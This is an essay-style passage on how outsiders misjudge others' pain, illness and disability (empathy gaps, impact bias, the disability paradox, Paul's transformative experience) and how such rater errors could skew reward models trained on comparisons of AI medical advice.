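Legal definitions of torture almost always depend on how severe the pain is, and the people who write and apply them are rarely in pain at the time. In four experiments reported in *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) had some people judge an interrogation tactic while feeling a mild version of the pain it produces, and others judge it without that pain. The people in pain were more likely to classify the tactic as torture, or as unethical.

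That difference shows that the two groups cannot both be right about the pain, but not which one is wrong. People in pain might overestimate what a prisoner would feel, people in comfort might underestimate it, or both might be true. The fourth experiment tested this by comparing estimates of how painful cold is with reports from people standing in it. The people who were not in the cold estimated too low, and Nordgren and colleagues concluded that their underestimation produced the disagreement.

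This is the most useful of the four results for judging welfare because it compares an outside estimate with a report someone made during the experience. It avoids a problem with verdicts about torture, which combine an estimate of pain with a moral opinion that the judge's own pain might shift directly. *Experiencing physical pain increases empathy towards others* (Levesque, 2016) describes two studies in which people in physical pain made more sympathetic moral judgements. If pain makes people more sympathetic in general, they may condemn an interrogation tactic more readily without having a better idea of how much it hurts.

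The experiments cannot show how large the error is for real torture, because researchers could not ethically compare outsiders' estimates with reports from someone undergoing it. They used cold that volunteers were willing to bear. In the projection-bias formula, the error is α times the difference between the two valuations, or 4 points in the example above. If a pain were worth −100 to the sufferer and still seemed like −2 to a comfortable judge, the error would be 49 points with the same α. This is only a guess about severe pain, and it would be wrong if the judge's valuation or α changed as the pain got worse.

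### Ten minutes later

Having people judge only the states they have been in may not be enough for them to judge those states well. In the third torture experiment, some participants felt the cold and made their judgements ten minutes later. They judged like people who had not felt the cold at all, which suggests that the effect of a pain on someone's judgement can disappear quickly.

Loewenstein proposed in 1996 that people gradually forget how strongly a visceral factor once drove them, until their own past behaviour puzzles them. His evidence includes a study by Christensen-Szalanski (1984), who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most wanted to avoid it, but once they were in labour and in pain, most changed their minds. This happened both with first-time mothers and with women who had given birth before, so having felt the pain previously had not helped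 women predict what they would choose when they felt it again.

Christensen-Szalanski thought the women were discounting the future, giving immediate pain much more weight than pain that was even slightly delayed. Loewenstein objected that some of them should then have changed their minds as labour approached, and none did before it started. Forgetting the pain, or failing to imagine it, therefore explains the timing better, but this doesn't settle which choice was better for the women. A woman might have had reasons to avoid anaesthesia that she still accepted a week later, and on Loewenstein's own account intense pain gets too much weight while it lasts. Choices made in pain therefore need more careful interpretation than reports of how much it hurts, which are good evidence.

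Experience can also make people feel that they understand others better without making them more accurate. Van Boven and co-authors describe research by Hodges and others in which new mothers expressed more concern for other new mothers than pregnant women who had never given birth did, and claimed to understand them better. But when they watched interviews with new mothers, they were no better than the pregnant women at working out what the interviewees were thinking. A developer who recruited raters because they felt sure they knew what a condition was like could therefore get no improvement in accuracy.

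Former patients may still have special knowledge of their illness, since being five years past dialysis is very different from being ten minutes past a brief chill. A former dialysis patient can probably still say which symptoms were hardest to live with, how the treatment divided up the week and what helped, even when they aren't thirsty. But the force of the feeling seems to fade. Alcoholics Anonymous has a way to deal with a similar problem. Its long-sober members keep hearing from newcomers who are miserable now, and Loewenstein cites the view that this keeps the long-sober members from forgetting how strong a craving can be. A developer who wants to know how much something hurts could likewise collect reports while people are hurting, and record whether each rater is in the state, has left it or has never been in it.

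### Judging others by way of oneself

Van Boven and colleagues think that people judge how someone in a different emotional situation feels in two steps. They first predict how they would feel in that situation themselves, and then adjust the prediction for any differences they see between themselves and the other person. An error in the first step carries over into the second, however good the adjustment is.

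In one of the studies behind this account, participants read about three hikers who had gone without food for several days in Alaska, then described what the hikers must have thought and felt. Without prompting, 79% mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place. The participants were students at a university known for outdoor sports, so they may have found this unusually easy. A later study therefore used experiences that half of the readers could never have. In it, 139 students read about either Tom, who had survived testicular cancer, or Sheila, whose son had nearly died during a long labour. They rated how much they had mentally changed places with the patient on a scale from −3 to +3. Women reading about Tom averaged +1.27 and men reading about Sheila averaged +0.98. Readers of the same sex as the patient scored higher, but both averages were still well above the midpoint.

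Just over half of the students listed an experience of their own that they considered similar, such as a serious flu, a boyfriend's infidelity or an unfair grade. Those students reported mentally changing places more than the others did. This is an everyday example of extrapolating from familiar states, and the students do not seem to have set a high standard for what counted as familiar.

Van Boven and Loewenstein tested the first step, the prediction about oneself, by varying how thirsty people were. They randomly chose whether to question visitors to a campus gym before or after at least 20 minutes of hard exercise. The visitors read about hikers lost in the woods without food or water. The share who thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger was 57% before exercise and 88% after. The share who thought thirst would bother them more if they were in the hikers' place rose by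 the same amount, from 61% to 92%. In the statistical analysis, the visitors' own thirst affected their predictions for the hikers only through their predictions for themselves, as the two-step account implies.

The hikers were fictional, so nobody can say which group was closer to the truth. The thirsty visitors may have understood something about being lost without water that the others missed, or they may have exaggerated the hikers' thirst because they were thirsty themselves. Anyone lost for days without food or water would be very hungry and very thirsty.

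### Projection and political opponents

If people use themselves as a model for others, they may stop doing so when the other person seems very different. O'Brien and Ellsworth tested this with political differences in *More Than Skin Deep* (2012). According to their article *Polar Opposites* (The Jury Expert, 2012), they approached 120 students in Michigan in January, half in a warm library and half at a nearby bus stop, where the temperature averaged 6°F (−14°C). The students read about a political campaigner who got lost on a winter hike. For some, the hiker was a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights, and for others a right-wing Republican who opposed them. The students then answered questions about what the hiker felt and said whether the hiker's politics were like their own.

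Among students who shared the hiker's politics, 94% of those at a cold bus stop thought that cold would be the worst part, compared with 57% of those in a warm library. Among students who did not, the figures were 55% at the bus stop and 63% in the library. The students also rated how cold the hiker felt, from 0 to 10. Those at the bus stop gave a like-minded hiker 7.8 and a political opponent 5.8, while those in the library gave about 5.5 in both cases. Being out in the cold therefore made little difference to how cold students thought an opponent felt.

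A second experiment, with 141 students, tested the effect of thirst. Everyone ate salty snacks, and the researchers randomly chose who also got water. When the hiker shared the students' politics, 71% of the students without water and 20% of those with it thought thirst would be the worst part for the hiker. When the hiker did not share their politics, the figures were 37% and 26%.

O'Brien and Ellsworth concluded that dissimilarity removes the effect. Their data clearly show that it shrinks the effect, but it is less clear whether any of the effect remains. With about 35 people in each group, the observed difference of 11 points (37% against 26%) is compatible with a true difference anywhere from −11 to 33 points. A difference near the top of that range would still be substantial projection.

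Their explanation is also less certain than the pattern itself. In earlier research, people seemed to rely on stereotypes when judging someone unlike themselves, but there is no obvious stereotype that Democrats or Republicans feel less thirsty. In a small follow-up, O'Brien and Ellsworth asked 62 Michigan students how much of a university's budget should go to food. For their own university, students who had not yet had lunch wanted 19%, and students who had eaten wanted 11%. For Ohio State, a rival, both groups said about 11%.

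These results weaken the idea that the gap could be corrected just by putting raters in the right state or hiring raters who are already in it. A rater with severe back pain might draw on that experience when judging a patient who seems similar to them, but not when judging one who seems different. An AI system's users may differ from its raters in country, age, religion and many other ways, and the experiments do not show which of these differences would have the same effect as political differences.

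### How well the findings hold up

The projection of thirst onto others has held up better than the many psychological findings from these years that failed to replicate. O'Brien and Ellsworth reproduced it for like-minded hikers, using salty snacks instead of exercise. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017) set out to replicate and extend the earlier work in two further studies, reported in *Projection of visceral needs*. They found that projection increased when they made people thirsty and did not let them drink. Like O'Brien and Ellsworth, they also found that similarity to the other person affects projection.

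The evidence for the ten-minute result is weaker because it depends on finding no difference between people who had recently felt the cold and people who had not, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. This result also matters most for choosing judges, so it most needs to be replicated, with longer and more severe experiences and with delays of a minute, an hour and a month.

Most participants in this research have been students, and the states studied have been mild. Researchers have used salty crackers as a proxy for dehydration and a cold bus stop as a proxy for exposure. Ethics rules make this hard to avoid, but the conclusions about severe suffering are therefore extrapolations from familiar states. The childbirth study is valuable because the pain was severe and the choice was real.

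Nobody can check a prediction about fictional hikers. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning avoided this problem by studying embarrassment, which researchers can safely cause. They offered some people $5 to dance to "Super Freak" in front of a large audience, and asked others in the same room only to imagine the offer. Both groups predicted what someone with the real offer would do, and the researchers could compare these predictions with what people actually chose. Across several studies of this kind, people who were not facing the performance themselves overestimated how willing others would be to perform, as expected.

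The evidence is much stronger for the direction of the error than for its size, and nobody has a reliable estimate of α for severe pain.

### From a comfortable rater to a reward model

Someone rating a chatbot's medical advice is probably sitting at a desk, reasonably warm and not in much pain. Suppose every rater judges the pain from the earlier example to be −6, when it is −10 to the patient. More ratings would not help, because the average would stay at −6, which is 4 points too mild. This figure is calculated from the formula, and the error in an actual reward model could be larger or smaller.

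An error of 4 points can reverse a recommendation. For example, a patient might have to choose between the pain, which is really worth −10, and a loss that raters correctly value at −8, such as giving up a sport. The patient would be better off accepting the loss. But the raters value the pain at −6, so the Bradley–Terry formula implies that 88% of them will choose it. If they had known how bad the pain was, 88% would have chosen the loss. A reward model trained on their comparisons learns to score the pain 2 points above the loss instead of 2 points below it.

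Developers often test a reward model on comparisons kept out of training, but this would not reveal the problem. Those comparisons come from the same comfortable raters, so a model would score well by reproducing their error. Comparing pains with one another might not reveal it either. If a second pain is worth −5 to the sufferer but looks like −1 from outside, raters with an α of 0.5 would put it at −3 and correctly rank it as milder than the pain they put at −6. The error shows up only when the pain is weighed against something that raters judge more accurately, and patients choosing a treatment usually have to make that kind of comparison.

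Changing who rates the pain would shift the average more than adding ratings. If one rater in ten were experiencing the pain and rated it −10, the average would move from −6 to −6.4, and if half were, it would reach −8. A developer who knew α, and how bad the pain looks to comfortable people, could instead work back from −6 to −10. But neither number can be recovered from the ratings, because unbiased raters judging a milder pain that really was worth −6 would have produced the same data.

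## Errors in predicting feelings, and life with illness or disability

Much of the evidence that people overestimate the harm of lasting illness comes from research on affective forecasting, or predicting how an event will make oneself or someone else feel.

### How a forecasting study works

Researchers measure errors in predicting feelings by comparing predictions with reports. They can ask people how they would feel if something happened, then ask the same people how they feel once it has. Or they can use two groups, forecasters, who predict how they would feel, and experiencers, who go through the event and report how they do feel. The error is then the difference between the two groups' averages. With separate groups, nobody can adjust a report to match an earlier prediction, but the groups have to be alike. Researchers can achieve this through random assignment when the event is reading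 a sad story, but they cannot assign people to have kidney failure.

In 1998, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues ran a study of this kind using a newspaper story about a child who had died. One group, the forecasters, saw only a short summary and estimated how bad the full story would make them feel. Another group, the experiencers, read the whole article, answered questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and then reported their feelings. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues ran a similar experiment with about 90 people in each group. On a nine-point scale, forecasters predicted 4.9 and experiencers reported 3.4.

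The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. Psychologists have found it in predictions about break-ups, football results, exam grades and HIV tests. People usually know whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but they overestimate by how much. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study in which kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, but afterwards reported a rise of 15.

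### Why forecasts overshoot

One explanation is focalism, the habit of thinking about the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. In a 1998 study, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman asked people in California and the American Midwest how satisfied they were with their lives, on a scale from −5 to +5. Both groups averaged about 2.8, but both predicted that Californians would be about 0.6 points more satisfied than Midwesterners. Californians did like their weather more, but it affected their overall satisfaction less than people assumed.

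Football fans also overestimate how much their team's results will affect their feelings, partly because they expect to think about the game more than they do. Timothy Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues asked some fans to fill in a diary of how they would spend the following days, including classes, meals and time with friends, before predicting their feelings. These fans made less extreme predictions but still overestimated the effect.

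People also overlook their own capacity to cope. After a setback they make sense of what happened, find compensations and change their aims, often without noticing. Gilbert and colleagues call these processes the "psychological immune system" and the failure to foresee its effects "immune neglect". In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues studied patients with a colostomy, an operation that brings the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where a bag collects the waste. They followed the patients for six months, starting a week after surgery. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted better and ended up more satisfied with their lives than those who could hope to have the operation reversed. Perhaps people come to terms with a condition sooner when they are not waiting for it to end. However, the researchers could not assign patients to a permanent or a reversible operation,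 so the illnesses behind the operations may explain part of the difference.

Another explanation is that people imagine the onset of a condition rather than living with it long term. Someone who tries to imagine life as a blind person tends to imagine going blind, which would be frightening and disorienting. They might predict those first days accurately but wrongly assume that the next twenty years would feel the same.

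These explanations overlap but suggest different remedies. Reminding forecasters of the rest of their lives would address focalism, while asking them how they might adapt would address immune neglect. For illness, the evidence favours asking about adaptation. Riis and colleagues cite two studies that make focalism a less plausible explanation of misjudged health conditions. Desmond, Brubaker and Ellner (2013), in *Decision-making strategies*, report that the gap between healthy people's estimates and patients' ratings shrinks when researchers draw attention to ways people could adapt.

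### How patients and outsiders rate the same condition

Desmond and her co-authors give two older examples of that gap, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while people not on dialysis estimated it at 0.39. Patients with colostomies rated theirs at 0.92, while people without them estimated it at 0.80.

Outsiders overestimated the loss from perfect health by similar amounts for dialysis (0.17) and a colostomy (0.12), but the colostomy error was much larger in proportion. They put the loss at 0.61 for dialysis, about 40% above the patients' 0.44, and at 0.20 for a colostomy, two and a half times the patients' 0.08. The dialysis gap is still large enough to change a decision. The invented assistant described earlier compared ten years on dialysis with four years of full health. Using the outsiders' score, it values the ten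 years at 3.9 healthy years and recommends the four. Using the patients' score, it values them at 5.6 and recommends dialysis.

Researchers call a related pattern the disability paradox: many people with serious disabilities say that their lives are good, although most outsiders would expect otherwise. The name comes from Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, who interviewed 153 people with a range of physical disabilities. Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021) report in *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* that 54.3% of Albrecht and Devlieger's respondents with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as excellent or good, while almost half did not.

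Mavaddat and co-authors interviewed 28 people in England four to six months after a stroke. Eight had significant physical disabilities but rated their health as good or excellent. They talked about small daily goals, support from family and therapists, and gratitude for having survived. One woman described getting in and out of the bath unaided, to someone else's astonishment. Seven others had little physical disability but rated their health as only fair or poor. They talked about pain, tiredness, low mood and worry about the future. An outsider who judged these people's health by how well they could walk or dress would have wrongly predicted many of their ratings.

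### A week of moods on dialysis

General ratings of quality of life do not show what patients' days are like, so Riis and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week the devices beeped at random moments, about once every 90 minutes during the day, and participants recorded what their mood had been just before each beep, on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times. Afterwards, participants estimated how much of the week they had spent at each of the five mood levels, and how much time they would spend at each in other circumstances.

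| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Reported during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Expected on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Expected with no history of kidney disease | 1.16 | |

The moods that patients and healthy people reported during the week did not differ statistically significantly. With groups this small, patients could have been slightly happier than healthy people, or about 0.3 less happy. Even a difference of 0.3 would be less than a third of the gap healthy people expected, since they rated their own typical week at 0.67 and a week on dialysis at −0.38.

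Patients made the corresponding mistake about health. They thought they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients may have imagined the joy of being cured, which would make this another case of people picturing the change. Even after adapting to illness themselves, patients apparently did not realize how much they had adapted.

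### Adaptation and its rivals

The simplest explanation of these results is that patients really do adapt and healthy people fail to foresee it. But patients might be exaggerating their happiness, the happiest patients might be the ones who join studies, or patients and healthy people might mean different things by the same rating.

Patients may overstate how good they feel, either to avoid seeming like complainers to the people who care for them or because they remember only their better moments. If so, their recollections of the week should have been more positive than their reports during it, but both averaged 0.70. Patients could still have overstated their mood at every beep, though that is harder to keep up 40 times than to do once in an interview. Healthy people remembered their week as worse than they had reported at the time. If the same negative bias affected their estimates of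 patients' moods, it would explain about 0.2 of the 1.1 points by which they underestimated mood on dialysis.

Selection is a more serious worry, because only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to most of those who declined, and those who answered rated their average mood at 0.74. Patients who dropped out had averaged 0.69 before they left. Neither figure suggests that the study had recruited unusually cheerful patients. But the checks could not cover people who had died or given up dialysis, and the study excluded people with dementia. All the patients had also been on dialysis for at least three months, so the results don't cover the first weeks of treatment.

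The stroke interviews are weaker evidence on this point because nobody in the sample had both a significant disability and poor self-rated health, and the researchers excluded people with severe language or cognitive problems. The interviews can help explain why some disabled people feel well, but they can't show how many do.

The hardest rival explanation to test is that patients change how they use the scale. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are They Really That Happy?*, contrast two patients whose ratings rise after they become disabled. One comes to care less about physical activity and more about spiritual life, and her life improves. The other's life is no better, but she now gives 70 out of 100 to a life she would once have rated lower. Researchers call both changes "response shift".

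People change their standards in some surveys. Older adults rate their health higher when the top of the scale is perfect health for someone their age than when it is perfect health for a 20-year-old. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, writes that people answer differently when they know researchers are surveying them as patients.

Lacey and co-authors used rankings to test whether this explains the gap. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions from 0 to 100. The conditions ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, and included lung disease, diabetes and misfortunes such as a bad marriage. Each group of patients ranked its own disease higher than others did. If patients had simply been giving higher numbers, they would have rated everything higher and left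 the order unchanged. But their average across all the conditions matched that of the people with neither disease, and people with lung disease rated diabetes much as everyone else did.

This is good evidence against a general change in how people use the scale, but weaker evidence against a more selective change. Someone with diabetes might judge diabetes by a lenient standard ("good, for a diabetic") while judging a bad marriage by the usual one, which would also move diabetes up the order. Riis and colleagues give another reason to doubt that scale use explains the gap. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, the gap was larger when the points on the scale were more clearly defined.

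Patients' ratings can also change because the thing they are rating has changed. In *A Matter of Taste?*, Pols and Limburg (2015) studied people in the Netherlands with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, as they decided whether to have a feeding tube. At first, patients saw the tube as a sign of decline and put it off. Later, when swallowing had become slow and choking a danger, the tube could bring relief. A patient who rates it higher at that stage may not have been mistaken either time.

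### Whether the questions create the bias

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that forecasters and experiencers often answer different questions, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and then ask how happy they will feel "in general". Later they ask how happy people feel in general, without mentioning the event. The wording matches, but someone who has just imagined an election victory may think the first question is about the victory. They would then predict how they will feel about the victory, later report how they feel in general, and seem to have predicted badly. This differs from focalism, in which people understand the question but get the answer wrong.

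Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 394 students who had a preferred candidate in the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the election, half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made almost no difference to their predictions. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters predicted 7.4 in general and 7.5 about his winning, and John McCain's supporters predicted 3.0 and 3.1.

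The wording of the question made a large difference after the election. Among students asked how they felt in general, both sides felt less strongly than they had predicted, which is the usual bias. Among students asked how they felt about the victory, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted. Predicted and reported happiness correlated at 0.89 for the question about the victory, but only 0.30 for the general question.

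In a separate study, the researchers asked 200 students how they had interpreted such a question. At least three-quarters of those who had answered the general version thought it was about the election result.

A third experiment clarified the question. Most of its 181 students got a lower exam grade than they expected. Among these students, those given the usual wording had predicted a general happiness of 4.4 out of 9 but later reported 6.4. Those who first answered two extra questions, about how happy they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood, predicted 5.4 and later reported 6.0. The extra questions cut the error by about two-thirds, from 1.9 points to 0.6.

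Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies, which had almost 10,000 participants in total. They measured overestimation in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When researchers asked after a delay, overestimation averaged 0.80 for general feelings and 0.37 for feelings about the event. When they asked immediately, it averaged 0.16 for general feelings and almost exactly zero for feelings about the event.

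Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), arguing that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted their claim, misclassified and miscoded others, and included experimental conditions designed to reduce the bias. Their corrections raised the estimated bias for questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53 for feelings reported after a delay, and from zero to as much as 0.50 for feelings reported immediately. Each estimate rested on about seven studies, so a few coding decisions could change it substantially. Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism might explain the results of the new experiments. People preoccupied with an event may read a general question as being about that event, and the extra questions about the exam may have broken the preoccupation.

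In their 2013 reply, Levine and colleagues pointed out that both extra questions were about the exam, and that students who answered them did not expect to think any less about their grade. In another experiment, about a fatal accident on a space station, expecting to dwell on the event and misreading the question each independently made predictions more extreme. Levine and colleagues also said that, under Wilson and Gilbert's own changes, general questions after a delay still produced the largest bias.

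Part of the dispute was about what counts as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert thought it obvious that people would still be thinking about an event two minutes later. The newspaper article experiment tested this. Forecasters predicted 4.9. People who reported their feelings immediately gave 4.3, compared with 3.4 after the questions about the writing and 2.9 after a two-minute neutral video, so feelings about the story faded within minutes. Levine and colleagues count the immediate result as showing no significant bias, but its gap of 0.6 is 40% of the gap after the questions about the writing. The experiment was too small to distinguish a true gap of zero from one of a full point.

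Later research suggests that how well people predict their feelings also depends on how important the event is. The Decision Lab's *Why do we overestimate our emotional reactions to future events?* reports that, in two 2026 studies, Moeck and colleagues found people predicted fairly well how they would feel on ordinary days and after everyday unpleasant events. Their errors were smaller than the errors people make about major events. Serious illness is a major event, so these findings give no reason to trust forecasts about it.

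Levine and colleagues have a strong case that unclear questions inflate the bias, but they accept that people may still overestimate how often they will think about an event and how long it will affect them. These errors matter most when judging a lasting illness. If welfare consists of how each moment feels, an outsider needs to know a patient's mood across the whole week, including the hours when the patient isn't thinking about the illness.

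Feelings about an event can matter even when they are rare. Levine and colleagues describe people whose everyday moods were the same before and after the attacks of September 11, but who felt intense anger and sadness when asked about the attacks. A dialysis patient might be cheerful on most afternoons and still grieve whenever she thinks about the career she gave up. An outsider might correctly predict her grief but mistake it for her usual mood.

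The dialysis results probably did not arise because healthy people misread the question. They had to divide a whole week among five levels of mood, and are unlikely to have thought this meant only the moments spent thinking about dialysis.

The study of lung disease and diabetes is more open to challenge. People with neither disease rated life with the lung condition at 54, while lung patients rated their own quality of life at 73. But the people with neither disease were rating a two-line description of breathlessness, while the patients were rating their whole lives. When patients rated the same description, the gap was about 3 points, judging by the published test statistics. For diabetes it was about 10 points, compared with 15 when patients rated their own lives. Much of the apparent error about lung disease may therefore come from comparing ratings of a symptom with ratings of a whole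 life. An overseer who rates a short description of an illness is in the same position as the raters who had neither disease.

The patients' own ratings also show that illness did some harm. People with neither disease rated their own quality of life at 83, while lung patients rated theirs at 73 and people with diabetes at 79.

### Errors in opposite directions

Outsiders underestimate acute pain, as the experiments with cold suggest, and probably underestimate some lasting conditions too. A developer therefore can't correct their ratings by moving them all up, which would work only if outsiders always exaggerated the harm of illness.

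Chronic pain is the clearest example of a physical condition that is hard to adapt to. The Happier Lives Institute cites research in which people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments, and other research in which migraines had lasting effects on psychological well-being. Depression and anxiety are also hard to adapt to. In one study, they were associated with much lower happiness than even extreme pain was. That comparison needs some care because low mood is part of depression, so a measure of happiness will reflect it.

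Attention may explain the difference. Someone who uses a wheelchair can spend an afternoon absorbed in work or conversation without thinking about their legs, whereas pain and depression interrupt both activities. Most people do not seem to expect this. When researchers asked whether people adapt better to paraplegia or to depression, respondents tended to choose depression, but the evidence points to paraplegia.

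Outsiders may overlook psychological needs more generally. In another study the institute describes, charity donors guessed how homeless people would rate the importance of various needs out of 10. They guessed 6.8 for psychological needs such as meaning and purpose, and 8.8 for physical needs such as food. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5.

Adaptation also varies with people's circumstances. Lacey and colleagues cite evidence that disabled people with little money adapt more slowly, and that many people do not fully recover from divorce or unemployment.

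The following invented ratings, on a scale where 10 is the best possible welfare, show why a single adjustment would fail.

| Condition | Outsiders' rating | True value | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of severe pain | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| A year with a permanent colostomy | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| A year of depression | 5 | 3 | −2 |

Suppose a developer learns from colostomy patients that outsiders rate life with a colostomy 3 points too low, and adds 3 to every rating in the training data. This corrects the colostomy rating but raises the depression rating from 5 to 8, increasing its error from 2 points to 5. A reward model trained on these ratings would score a year of depression as no worse than a year with a colostomy. Applying the average correction instead would leave every rating almost as wrong as before, because the errors nearly cancel and the average is only −0.3.

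A useful correction would have to depend on the condition and probably on how long the person has had it. For example, outsiders may underestimate the pain of the first days after a colostomy operation but overestimate the patient's unhappiness a year later.

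## The argument from transformative experience

Correcting outsiders' ratings makes sense only if the ratings contain some information about the state in question. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people have no rational basis for assigning a value to certain experiences until they have had them. Her main example is having a first child.

### Paul's premises

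Someone deciding whether to have a child will often imagine life as a parent, imagine life without children, and pick whichever seems better. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues that nobody can choose rationally in this way. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, spells out the assumptions behind her argument. With those included, it runs roughly as follows:

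1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to put at least a rough value on each outcome.
2. Part of an outcome's value is its "subjective value", which depends on what it would be like for that person to live through it.
3. The person has to find this part by imagining living through the outcome.
4. People can imagine an outcome in this way only if they have already had an experience of that kind.
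5. A person without children has never had an experience of the same kind as having a child.

It follows that people cannot know the subjective value of having a child until they have one. They therefore cannot rationally choose to have a child, or to stay childless, based on what they think having one would be like.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and they could not have learned this any other way. She calls it personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. Having a child is often both, while tasting Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative. The five premises concern what people can know before the experience. Changed preferences raise the separate problem of whether the old or the new ones should count.

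Paul accepts that a prospective parent might correctly guess the value of having a child, but she argues that the guess would not be rational because the parent has no evidence for it. She also allows that people can choose on other grounds, noting that in the past they often had children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm.

### Strong and weak cases

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every scientific fact about colour. When she finally sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Paul adds that Mary could not have known beforehand how she would react. She might find red delightful or terrifying, and even if she knew it would frighten her, she would not know how intense the fear would be.

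Thomas Nagel made a similar point about bats, which find their way by listening for echoes. *What Imagination Teaches* (Kind, 2018) quotes a passage in which Nagel tries to imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight and spending the day upside down in an attic. He wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat, but this tells him only what it would be like for him to behave like one.

Parenthood is a weaker case than Mary's or the bat's. Mary has never seen any colour and no human has a bat's sonar, but most childless adults have loved someone, lost sleep, worried about a relative and held a baby. Paul replies that looking after other people's children is too different, because it does not involve pregnancy, childbirth, the hormonal changes that mothers and fathers go through, or seeing one's own newborn for the first time. She asks how anyone could accept that a first taste of Vegemite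 is epistemically transformative but deny it of having a child. Yet Vegemite may be harder to imagine, because it is a single taste, whereas parenthood lasts for years and has many parts, some of them familiar.

Paul has since worked with psychologists on a way to measure how new an experience is. In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated agent to move around a flat 10 × 10 grid and identify which of four shapes was on it. The agent could see the shapes only from the side. The researchers then either added a third dimension, so that the agent could jump up and look down, or enlarged the flat grid to 12 × 12. They measured how long the agent took to learn its new world and compared this with the time taken by an agent whose earlier knowledge they had scrambled.

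| New world | Learning time with earlier knowledge | Learning time with scrambled knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Third dimension | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |
| Larger flat grid | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |

Earlier knowledge made learning almost nine times faster on the larger grid but did not help in three dimensions. Ongchoco and colleagues propose this lack of benefit as a sign of epistemic transformation, which they treat as a matter of degree. The comparison is not entirely even, because identifying a shape from above is so easy that there was little learning time to save. The simulation gives a clear meaning to the claim that familiar experience does not help with a new one. But "knowledge" here means knowing how to act, so the simulation cannot show whether anyone could know what a third dimension is like before seeing it.

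### Is this just uncertainty?

Villiger reports the objection, made by Yoaav Isaacs among others, that transformative choices are simply choices with a lot of uncertainty, which decision theory already has methods for handling. Suppose a woman thinks that having a child is equally likely to be worth 20 or −10 to her, and that staying childless is worth 0. Having a child is worth 5 on average, so on the standard theory she should have one, and she needs only her current preferences to decide.

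Paul replies that the woman has no basis for the numbers 20 and −10. Even rules for choosing without probabilities need values for the outcomes. A cautious diner can follow the "maximin" rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because they know what good steak and bad seafood are like. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can call the possible outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting", but does not know how delicious or how disgusting it might be. Paul (2012), in *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, had already argued that the fault lies in thinking of these life choices as rational when people make them in the ordinary way, rather than in decision theory.

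The reply is convincing if the woman got her numbers by imagining motherhood, but less convincing as a reason to think that no range of values is reasonable. Paul allows that a foreigner could rationally try Vegemite for a large cash reward, because the money would outweigh the taste, whatever it turned out to be. But the money is certain to outweigh the taste only if there is a limit to how bad the taste could be. Somebody who had no idea how bad it could be would have no reason to think the money was enough.

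People can sometimes put limits on the value of an experience they have never had. Paul thinks that prospective parents have no reasonable way to narrow the range, and the range is much wider for parenthood than for Vegemite. Many parents feel joy when a child is born, and many have postnatal depression. The disagreement is about how wide the range is and whether the same choice is best across the whole range.

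### Letting other values decide

Another objection is that people can choose a life for reasons other than what it will be like. According to Villiger, several philosophers think that these other reasons are often enough for a rational choice, except for people who care almost exclusively about how things feel. Antti Kauppinen goes further, arguing that people should base major life choices on something objectively valuable that fits their commitments and builds on their past efforts. A couple might want to raise a child because they value family life, and accept that some of it will be miserable.

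Paul answers that the unknown subjective value could be large enough to "swamp" everything else. Suppose the couple's other reasons make having a child worth 4 more than staying childless. If the subjective value could add or subtract at most 3, they should have the child, but if it could add or subtract 20, their other reasons do not settle the matter. Villiger defends Paul on this point, arguing that subjective value can always outweigh the values people can assess beforehand.

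This defence creates a problem for Paul's own solution. She suggests that people decide whether to become parents by asking whether they want to discover what parenthood is like, however it turns out. But if unknown misery could outweigh a couple's commitment to family life, it could presumably also outweigh their interest in discovery. Villiger reports that critics have made this objection and that Paul has not explained why discovery should be an exception.

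### Building on similar experiences

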